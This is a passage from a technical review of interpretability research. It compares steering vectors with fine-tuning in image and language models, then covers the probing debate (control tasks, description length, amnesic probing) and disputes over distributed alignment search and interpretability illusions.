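The evidence from video models is more limited. Meral and colleagues tested six public models and found that only two had clearly gained from reinforcement learning. The interval for Wan2.2 runs from 76 to 106 per cent. A score can exceed 100 because the fit copies velocities, not rewards, so whatever it fails to copy can raise or lower the score.

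Steering vectors are usually averages, but here averaged vectors did much worse than fitted ones. Each was the difference between the tuned and original models' block outputs, averaged over prompts and tokens. For PickScore, the averaged vectors point roughly the right way but are too short. Scaling them to the length of the fitted vectors raised their gain from 0.95 points to 1.23, against 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For requested text, their direction is wrong as well. When Meral and colleagues removed the fitted vectors' component along the averaged direction, 96 per cent of the gain remained. A poor result from an averaged vector is therefore weak evidence that no fixed vector would work.

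The fitted vectors aren't unique. Two vectors fitted for requested text from different starting values achieved almost the same gain, but their cosine similarity was only 0.33, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Several checks make it unlikely that the vectors only exploit the scoring programs. In one study, 25 raters preferred the steered model's pictures to the original model's about 60 per cent of the time and had no clear preference between the steered and tuned models' pictures. The vectors also reproduced side effects of fine-tuning, such as reduced colour variation. The PickScore-tuned model's pictures have 55.0 per cent of the original's colour variation, and the steered model's have 54.2 per cent. Random vectors of the same lengths lowered PickScore by 4.7 points.

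For requested text, the vectors recovered 94.4 per cent of the reward gain but closed only 68.9 per cent of the gap in velocity predictions between the frozen and tuned generators, so they do not fully reproduce the tuned generator. About a third of the change reinforcement learning made to the predictions, measured by squared error, seems to matter little for the score.

Meral and colleagues then trained only the vectors with reinforcement learning, starting from zero and without using the tuned models. On SD3.5-M, the vectors achieved 104.6 per cent of the LoRA's gain for rendering requested text and 103.6 per cent for PickScore. The shortfall in the fitted vectors therefore comes from the fitting, and fixed vectors are enough for these two rewards, much as they were in the earlier reasoning experiments on language models.

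### How one constant changes each picture differently

The same fixed vectors can help a generator write "EXIT" on one sign and "HELLO" on another, although they contain neither word. The frozen attention layers make this possible.

In SD3.5-M the picture and the prompt each have their own tokens, and every token can attend to both kinds. Let m be the share of its attention that an image token gives to the text. If the same vector δ is added to every text key, each text token's exponentiated score is multiplied by the same factor, and the share changes from m to m′:

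m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) × exp(q·δ / √d)

Here q is the image token's query and d is the number of coordinates in the attention head. The query differs between image tokens, so the same δ affects them differently. Suppose two image tokens each split their attention evenly between text and picture. If the exponential is 3 for the first, its text share rises from a half to three quarters. If it is one third for the second, its text share drops to a quarter. The first token now takes in more of the prompt's content, whether the prompt contains "EXIT" or "HELLO".

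This calculation is simplified. In the real network, the vector passes through a normalisation step before it affects the keys, so the shift differs somewhat between text tokens. The vector also changes the values that the image tokens read.

Meral and colleagues tested whether the gain comes through this route by running the steered generator with its image tokens attending to the text keys and values of the unsteered one. Only 20.5 per cent of the gain for requested text and 10.5 per cent of the PickScore gain remained. The same replacement in the models tuned by reinforcement learning left 26.4 and 24.5 per cent, so the gains from both steering and reinforcement learning depend mostly on what the image tokens receive from the text.

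That alone shows only a fairly loose resemblance, because any change to how the model uses its prompt might transfer this way. Swapping keys and values gives more specific evidence. The model tuned for requested text kept 95.2 per cent of its gain when it used keys and values from a generator steered for the same reward, but 44.0 per cent when the generator was steered for PickScore. The vectors for requested text therefore put much the same information into the text stream as reinforcement learning did.

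### Teaching a generator a new face

The vectors worked less well when training introduced something new. DreamBooth is a supervised method that teaches an image generator a specific subject from a few pictures. Meral and colleagues invented six people, made ten pictures of each with other generators, and trained a DreamBooth LoRA on FLUX.1-dev for each person. They then fitted fixed vectors to each LoRA, as they had done for the models tuned by reinforcement learning.

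A face-recognition network measured how closely the results resembled the right person. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the LoRA's gain, but for some people the steered pictures had the right general look and showed a different person. On four public DreamBooth models, the vectors recovered 73 to 95 per cent but lost details such as the painted face of a toy cat.

Meral and colleagues also fitted a small LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors. It recovered 81 to 91 per cent for the six invented people, more than the vectors did for each, and 94 to 100 per cent for the public subjects. Since the parameter counts were equal, the difference must come from the form of the change or from where in the network it acts, as the LoRA was applied to the attention layers.

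They made the same comparison for seven of the models tuned by reinforcement learning. On six, they detected no difference between the small LoRA and the vectors. On the seventh, the Wan2.1 video model, the LoRA did far worse, at 69.7 per cent against the vectors' 111.9. The LoRA's ability to respond to the input helped with new faces but apparently not with the reward gains, at least at this size.

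### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further down in size. Even a rank-one LoRA has about three million parameters when an engineer applies it throughout an eight-billion-parameter model. Their method, TinyLoRA, can train as few as one. It changes a weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly (the experiments keep the top two). The P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many matrices across the network can share them. Thirteen such numbers take 26 bytes.

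A TinyLoRA has far fewer trained parameters than a single steering vector, but it changes the weights, so its effect depends on the input. It is evidence about how few parameters need to be trained, but it doesn't directly show how much a fixed vector can achieve.

Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

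The size of the gain depends on which baseline score is used for the untrained model. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a figure taken from other researchers, and 91.8 per cent after training with 13 parameters on a different set of problems. On those figures the gain is 3.6 points, not 15. The baselines probably differ so much because of differences in the prompt or in how the graders extract the answer, and training the 13 parameters may partly fit the model to the grader.

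On the harder problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the score rose from 3.3 to 16.0 per cent. On average across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87 per cent.

The result also varies by model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Larger Qwen models needed fewer parameters than smaller ones to get close to their best score.

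### Why reward training needs so little

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between the two kinds of training by how much information the model must absorb in each. A written solution contains useful steps along with the writer's choice of words, layout and order. Supervised training rewards the model for predicting all of it, since nothing in the data marks which parts matter, so details that don't help use up the limited capacity of a small update.

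In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, and the only outside information is whether each one was right, which is at most one bit per attempt. Four attempts at a problem supply at most four bits, while supervised fine-tuning on a 100-token solution supplies 100 bits if the model's loss averages one bit per token. Because the model also makes new attempts in every round, training keeps reinforcing features that correlate with correct answers, while the effects of accidental features tend to cancel out.

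This makes it plausible that reward training can use a small update, but it doesn't explain why 13 parameters are enough. The GSM8K runs went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each, so the rewards could supply at most 90,000 bits, while the update can store only 208. Morris and colleagues offer a theory they have not tested, which is that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and have to change only its style, for instance by writing longer answers, which earlier work had linked to better results in mathematics.

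Adila and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on worked solutions. Its GSM8K score rose from 10.2 per cent to 84.3 per cent with a linear adapter and to 81.5 per cent with a LoRA. The model could almost certainly do school arithmetic beforehand, so much of the rise probably came from changes in the form or length of its answers.

Supervised training on somebody else's solutions pulls the model towards text it wouldn't have written, whereas reinforcement learning uses text the model generates itself. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might give different results.

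The image experiments help to separate these explanations. When Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to a tuned generator, they were doing supervised training. The vectors had to imitate another model's outputs and never saw a reward, and yet they recovered at least 90 per cent of the gain on all six image models. The same procedure did less well when the model to imitate had learned a new face. So a small or constant update doesn't need a reward signal. It works well when the target is close to something the original model can already produce, and reinforcement learning tends to yield such targets because it can only strengthen what the model sometimes does. (Whether success with a small update shows that an ability was there beforehand is a harder question.)

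Reward training and supervised training therefore differ partly in what people use them to teach. All eight tuned models were trained with the same broad family of reinforcement-learning methods, and DreamBooth was the only supervised case. None of these studies used rewards to teach a generator a new face.

### Style and concepts

People more often use steering vectors to change the manner or subject of a reply than to improve a model's mathematics. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this use with 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two Gemma-2 chat models include each one in their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer 0 to 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

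Simply asking won. The ranking in early 2025, averaged over both models, was as follows.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 |
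| Plain trained steering vector | 0.026 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break hidden states into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label these directions afterwards and can steer the model with them. Wu and colleagues note that poor labels explain at least part of the sparse autoencoder's low score.

ReFT-r1 is the most informative entry because it is an ordinary fixed vector at test time. A single direction is trained both to detect a concept and to produce it, and the steering strength during training depends on how strongly the text already shows the concept. The resulting vector scored more than twice as high as the mean-difference vector and came fairly close to LoRA. The plain trained vector, which has the same form at test time, scored lowest.

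The form of the intervention therefore can't explain the difference between them. The scaling may explain some of it. Wu and colleagues gave the other directions a standard length and searched for the best strength. They let the plain vector learn its own length but still multiplied it by a strength in the same way. A vector that already has a suitable length could easily end up much too strong after this multiplication.

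The test also limits how far we can generalise from the results on image generators. Prompting worked best of all, so the Gemma models could clearly write about the concepts, but no fixed vector came close to prompting on the larger model. Evidently, a model can have an ability that one vector at one layer fails to bring out. Meral and colleagues used vectors throughout the network and fitted them on thousands of pictures, whereas Wu and colleagues had 144 examples per concept, half of which did not contain the concept.

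On a different task, the order reversed and steering beat LoRA. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its steering vectors are mean differences that act on the attention queries in every head of every layer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for true and informative answers was 46.1 without any intervention, 55.4 with a LoRA and 66.1 with the vectors. The vectors stayed ahead at every training-set size tested.

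Such strong steering lowered the average score on four tests of other abilities from 59.6 to 26.6 with the vectors and to about 34 with LoRA. Luo and colleagues traced the loss to attention. Shifting every query by the same vector changes which tokens get the most attention, and heads attended less to the few tokens that carried the necessary facts. One steered model wrote that "the cost of the pizza is not provided" although the question had stated it.

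They repaired this by taking the fifth of heads most at risk and removing the part of each vector that moves attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. The TruthfulQA score stayed at 65.9, and the score for other abilities recovered to 55.5. This is an impressive result for a fixed vector, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven because the repair used 4,000 extra examples of ordinary tasks and the LoRA had no such extra data. Some of those examples came from GSM8K, which is also used to test the other abilities. Luo and colleagues tried one standard LoRA setting and say they did not intend a full comparison with fine-tuning.

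### Parameter count and input dependence

Parameter count doesn't separate steering vectors from fine-tuning in these results. TinyLoRA, which anyone would classify as fine-tuning, improved a language model by training 13 parameters, fewer than any useful steering vector has. More parameters don't reliably bring more of the gain either. Meral and colleagues cut the LoRAs from reinforcement learning down to rank one, which left them with about twice as many parameters as the vectors. These reduced LoRAs kept 43.1 per cent of the PickScore gain and 62.8 per cent of the gain for requested text, well below the vectors. A LoRA trained from the start at the vectors' size matched their performance, so the loss came from cutting down an already trained LoRA rather than from its small size.

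Input dependence matters, though less often than the formulas suggest. A frozen network can turn a fixed vector into a different change for each prompt if it already does the prompt-specific computation. When the change itself had to carry detailed new content, as with the invented faces, an input-dependent update did better than a fixed vector of the same size. The ListOps results also suggest that input dependence matters, although the adapter that did well there was larger than the fixed vectors.

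Making an intervention depend on the input can also limit its effect on inputs it wasn't meant to change. Luo and colleagues compared two earlier methods that act on the outputs of attention heads. One adds a fixed vector, and the other scales its intervention by how active the selected parts of the head already are. The fixed version scored 66.8 on TruthfulQA and averaged about 26 on other abilities, while the input-dependent version scored 75.9 and about 45. Their own repaired vectors, which are also fixed, preserved other abilities even better than the input-dependent version but scored lower on TruthfulQA. A carefully chosen fixed vector can therefore make up for some of its lack of flexibility.

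## What did the dispute over probes settle about fitted tools?

High scores show that a trained intervention can control a model, but not how much of the result was already in the model. Researchers had a similar dispute, mainly from 2019 to 2022, about probes, which are also small trained objects attached to a frozen network. A probe that reads a property well may have found it in the hidden states, or it may have learned the task from its training labels. The dispute produced ways to tell these cases apart, which partly carry over to trained interventions. It also led to wide agreement that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read. How simple a probe should be is still a matter of judgement.

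### Random labels

Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from the model's hidden state for that word, and is right 97 per cent of the time. The hidden states may encode part of speech. Or they may encode only the word's identity, and the probe may have learned from its training labels that "dog" is a noun and "ate" is a verb.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising labels. Their control task keeps the same text and the same set of labels but gives each distinct word a label at random. If "dog" is assigned the label "adverb", every "dog" in the text counts as an adverb, whatever the sentence. The network cannot have learned this labelling, because the experimenters invented it. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label, and it has to guess at words missing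 from its training text.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang calculated it for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model from before transformers became widespread.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
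| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes label real parts of speech almost equally well, but the largest can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, left the largest probe's selectivity at about 4. Low selectivity means only that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did.

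Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's first two layers. The linear probe scored slightly lower on the second layer than on the first (96.6 per cent against 97.2), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may not encode grammar any better and may simply make it easier to tell which word is which.

A control task detects only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls tests for this by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main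 layers beat this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Is there any reason to restrict a probe?

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the hidden states encode grammar or has "just learned the task". Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called this a false dichotomy. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which seeing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

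I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about the label. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, so on this view, deliberately weakening a probe only makes the estimate worse.

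By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add to the information it contains about a label. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, computes its hidden states from a sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence gives different hidden states, they can't contain less either, because the sentence could in principle be reconstructed from them. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that a perfect probe measures a fact about the language and reveals nothing about BERT.

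The mathematics is sound, but it takes for granted the rule that connects hidden states to labels, and Hewitt and Liang worried that the probe supplies this rule. The argument also makes it nearly trivial to claim that information is present in the hidden states. If the text determines whether a request is polite, that information is present in the hidden states, but it is equally present in the raw text.

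Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, which is a large part of learning a language, and that random labels remove ambiguity. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues showed that real probes fall short of the perfect probe their theory assumes. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. In English, knowing BERT's hidden state cut the uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText cut it to 0.39. BERT did better in only five languages, and in Turkish it seemed to contain less information than fastText, which the theory rules out. This happened because real probes learn from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues therefore accept that researchers should study ease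 of extraction, but they leave its definition to future work.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a measure of that effort a few weeks earlier. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe would let Bob predict most of the labels, so Alice would need few bits to correct the errors. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to describe it count too.

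One way to account for the probe is to count the bits needed to encode its weights. Another is to send the labels in portions. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent without a probe, then she and the receiver train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new portion. If the hidden states have a clear structure, the probe can learn it from a few examples, and the later portions take few bits. Random labels take more bits because the probe has to learn them word by word.

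Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's random labels. At the word-embedding layer, which ignores context, a large probe scored higher on the random labels than on the real ones, 96.3 per cent against 93.7. Description length gave the sensible ranking, with 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones. At the next layer, the figures were 470 and 85 kilobits. The method also prunes unneeded units from the probe. At this second ELMo layer, the pruned probe had hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real labels, and of 272 and 260 for the random ones.

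At the embedding layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe designs, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Description length is the best answer the dispute produced, because it replaces the question of whether a probe reads the representation or learns the task with a measure of how much the probe had to learn. Researchers must still choose a family of probes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) makes that choice explicit by weighing accuracy against complexity, on the ground that researchers can game either one alone.

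Comparing a network's layers can sometimes help test whether a probe is computing the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could read the correct result of a sum with over 90 per cent accuracy, including when the model answered wrongly. If the probes were doing the arithmetic themselves, they would need only the numbers in the question, which other probes read almost perfectly from early layers. But the result could be read accurately only from deeper layers. The paper's explanation is that the probes refine a partial result that the model has already computed.

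### From presence to use

Even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the judgement. A probe could still identify tense from a network trained on this data with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

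Much of the information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained earlier. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for this type of network on the full ordinary data fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. These were small pre-transformer networks, but one clear case is enough to show that a network can carry information that does not help with its task.

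In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it and observing the effect on the model's word predictions. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it relied on. They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

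Before any deletion, BERT's final hidden states gave the right word about 94 per cent of the time. (The word was visible in the input, which is why the figure is so high.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
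| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes could detect where phrases start and end, but deleting this information slightly improved the predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt the predictions a great deal, even compared with the random control. The evidence that grammatical relations matter is much weaker, since deleting the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage.

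Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to show that the two are generally unrelated, and the phrase boundaries are more convincing as a counterexample. But the result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word so that BERT had to guess it, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries to some extent when guessing a missing word.

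Probing was still widely used when Belinkov (2022) reviewed it in *Probing Classifiers*, although several studies had shown its limitations. Barez and colleagues, who cite the review, don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

Work on newer models supports this. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares probes with interventions in models trained on both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe read spatial information and editing a single direction had the expected effect. In BAGEL, a probe also read spatial information, but editing one or several directions had no selective effect on spatial answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a model picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer found the right value in 73.9 per cent of them, so in those cases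 the model had the information but did not use it.

Some of what a probe detects may also be obvious from the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses probes to predict when a 70-billion-parameter model's responses will go off course, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. A probe on a much smaller model, which never produced those responses, reached 0.72 because the prompts were more ambiguous in the cases where the larger model went off course. The paper therefore also intervenes on the hidden states.

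### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for hidden states to represent a property. The states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the states to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and allows that hidden states can meet them to different degrees.

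A successful probe is enough to show that a hidden state contains information. To test whether the model uses that information, an experimenter reduces it while leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. To test whether the information is wrong, she corrects it and checks whether the output gets better. Harding's example is a model that calls "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. If it does so because its hidden state marks "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the mark to a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

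It is hard to erase one property from a model without changing others. Suppose BERT must choose between "wave" and "waves" in "The man with the children ___ at us", and it becomes unsure after an experimenter erases information about whether each noun is singular or plural. BERT may be unsure because it used that information, or because the edit also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject. Harding therefore asks that probes for other properties give nearly the same readings after the edit as before. Amnesic probing may not meet this standard, because the directions it deletes may overlap with those for other properties. It may also leave information about the erased property that non-linear probes can still read.

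Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers could read a hidden state. This gives a reason for restricting probes, one that Pimentel and colleagues' argument doesn't address. If later layers can't look up memorised labels for individual words, a probe that does so is a poor stand-in, however much information it extracts. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the related point that information one brain area never passes on to others plays no part in behaviour and may not deserve to be called a representation.

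The third condition is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has counterparts of the first two conditions but omits the third, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

A politeness probe can therefore meet the first condition, but it gives no evidence for the second. It can't establish the third either, because when it classifies a polite request as rude, the mistake may be in the hidden state or in the probe.

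A trained politeness vector may fail even the first condition, so an experimenter would have to check whether the unmodified model's hidden states differ along that direction between polite and rude exchanges. Adding the vector shows that later layers respond to it, but the second condition, use, requires that they normally rely on information in that direction. She could test this by erasing the direction and checking whether the model's ordinary politeness declines. For the third condition, she would need a case where the model was rude because its hidden state wrongly marked the situation as informal, and where correcting that error changed the reply. Steering alone can't show this, because a strong enough vector would make the reply polite even if the hidden state had been right.

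### Why training the intervention reopens the question

Intervention seemed to solve the problem because an edited hidden state passes through the rest of the network, while a probe's output is never fed back into it. If the reply changes, the frozen layers must have responded to the edit. This is clearest in whole-state patching, which involves no training. Harding points out that even then, the experimenter assumes that the run supplying the patched state represented its own input correctly.

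An intervention's success is weaker evidence about the network when the intervention was trained to achieve it. A probe is trained to predict the labels, so high accuracy is weak evidence about the network. A steering vector is trained to make the desired replies more likely, so getting those replies is weak evidence that the network normally produces them in the same way. Good results on new prompts rule out simple memorisation of the training replies, but they are still weak evidence about the network, because a probe that has learned its task also works on new sentences.

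Control tasks partly apply to fitted tools. Subramani and colleagues in effect measured selectivity when they trained vectors to reproduce random strings as well as real sentences. Memorisation is also less of a danger with a single steering vector, which has about 4,000 numbers for a typical seven-billion-parameter model, compared with about 46,000 weights in Hewitt and Liang's linear probe.

But the vector's small size doesn't limit what the frozen layers do with it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a similar problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests in the paper had suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions whether a control score measures the probe alone, since that would require the probe to learn the random labels from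 whatever representations it was given.

Description length has the same limitation for interventions. If a few numbers are enough to produce a complex behaviour, that supports the latent-ability claim, but it does not show whether the network ever produces the behaviour in the same way without the intervention.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that when a tool such as distributed alignment search uses training to locate a variable inside a network, the variable may exist only for the inputs used in the search. They add that more powerful tools are more prone to this overfitting. Geiger and colleagues therefore put weight on whether the result still predicts the model's behaviour when the task changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as giving prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

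## Does a learned intervention show the network's own effect or one that training added?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) performs an interchange intervention, copying part of a hidden state from one run of the network into another. It uses gradient descent to find a part that gives the desired answer when copied. A good score looks like safer evidence than the success of a steering vector, because the copied values come from the network itself, while a steering vector's values all come from training. However, researchers have disputed since 2023 whether choosing the part this way can produce effects that the network doesn't have on its own.

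### How DAS tests a hypothesis

GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, can usually complete sentences such as "When Mary and John got to the shop, John handed the milk to" with the right name, here "Mary". One hypothesis is that the model computes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause and then outputs the other name. Researchers write such a hypothesis as a causal model, a short program whose intermediate variables they can set by hand. The only intermediate variable in this one is the position of the repeated name.

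The experimenter needs a base input, such as the sentence above, and a source input in which the variable has a different value, such as the same sentence beginning "When John and Mary". She runs the network on the base input but replaces part of one hidden state with its value from the source run. She makes the matching change in the causal model by setting the variable to "first", so the causal model picks the second name in the base input and predicts "John". If the copied part carries the variable, GPT-2 should also predict "John".

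DAS makes the copy with the interchange formula that LoReFT later adapted. Training starts from a random subspace and adjusts it over many pairs of inputs while the network's weights stay frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss as the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the causal model's answer after the copy.

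The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of new pairs on which the patched network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) interpret a score of 100 per cent as showing that the causal model faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. They place more confidence in the causal model as the score rises. They reached about 70 per cent for the position of the repeated name, using one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2.

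Researchers then infer that the subspace holds the variable and that the network uses it there. The second claim is about the unmodified network, but the score comes from a run with the intervention applied.

### A route the network does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is

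0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but is zero for every input. Only the third carries the signal from input to output. The table shows the results of copying different parts of the state from a run on 5 into a run on 1.

| Part copied | Resulting state | Output |
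|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected first unit with the dormant second unit. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and not at all in the second. Copying along this direction adds 2 to each unit, and the second unit's output weight of 2 turns its change into the missing 4. The direction gets a perfect interchange score, just like the third unit, although the network normally sends nothing through the second unit.

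Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that later heads use it to determine which name the model outputs. The MLP block of layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Its output matrix turns 3,072 features into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its feature space cannot affect the block's output.

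They trained one direction on these features and another on the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on new names and sentence templates. The table shows the percentage by which each copy reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the log-odds in the patched runs favour the wrong name on average, as intended.

| Part copied | MLP features | Residual stream |
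|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same, without its disconnected component | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole state | −8 | 123.6 |

When Makelov and colleagues copied all the MLP features, GPT-2 became slightly more confident in the right name, but copying one learned direction among them cut the log-odds by nearly half. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed a component of the direction that has no effect when copied alone. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, although the component removed there was disconnected only from the three heads known to choose the name. They therefore accept the residual-stream direction as faithful to GPT-2's computation and recommend running DAS on the residual stream.

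They expect misleading directions in most MLP blocks between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The block's features will usually correlate with the signal, and some combination of them can write to the direction the later component reads.

The same thing can happen when researchers edit weights. ROME changes a fact that a model recalls by making a rank-one change to an MLP block's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate these edits by intervening on one direction of the block's features, and that intervention depended almost entirely on a disconnected component. This may explain other researchers' finding that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

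### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the term "illusion". They first show that, by the test of removing the disconnected component, the third unit of the small network would also count as an illusion, although both sides accept it as the right direction. The output depends on the state only along (0, 2, 1), so the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Copying along only the first component moves the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

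That result depends on the length of the vector. The part of the vector that affects the output is shorter than one, so an interchange along it copies too little. Direct calculation shows that scaling this part to length one gives an output of 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues say that scaling would make the result even worse. The diagonal also passes the test when scaled, because the part of it that affects the output lies along (0, 2, 1) too and gives the same output of 5. Since both directions fail without scaling, the test doesn't distinguish them in this network either way. It was more informative in GPT-2, where it removed most of one direction's effect and little of the other's.

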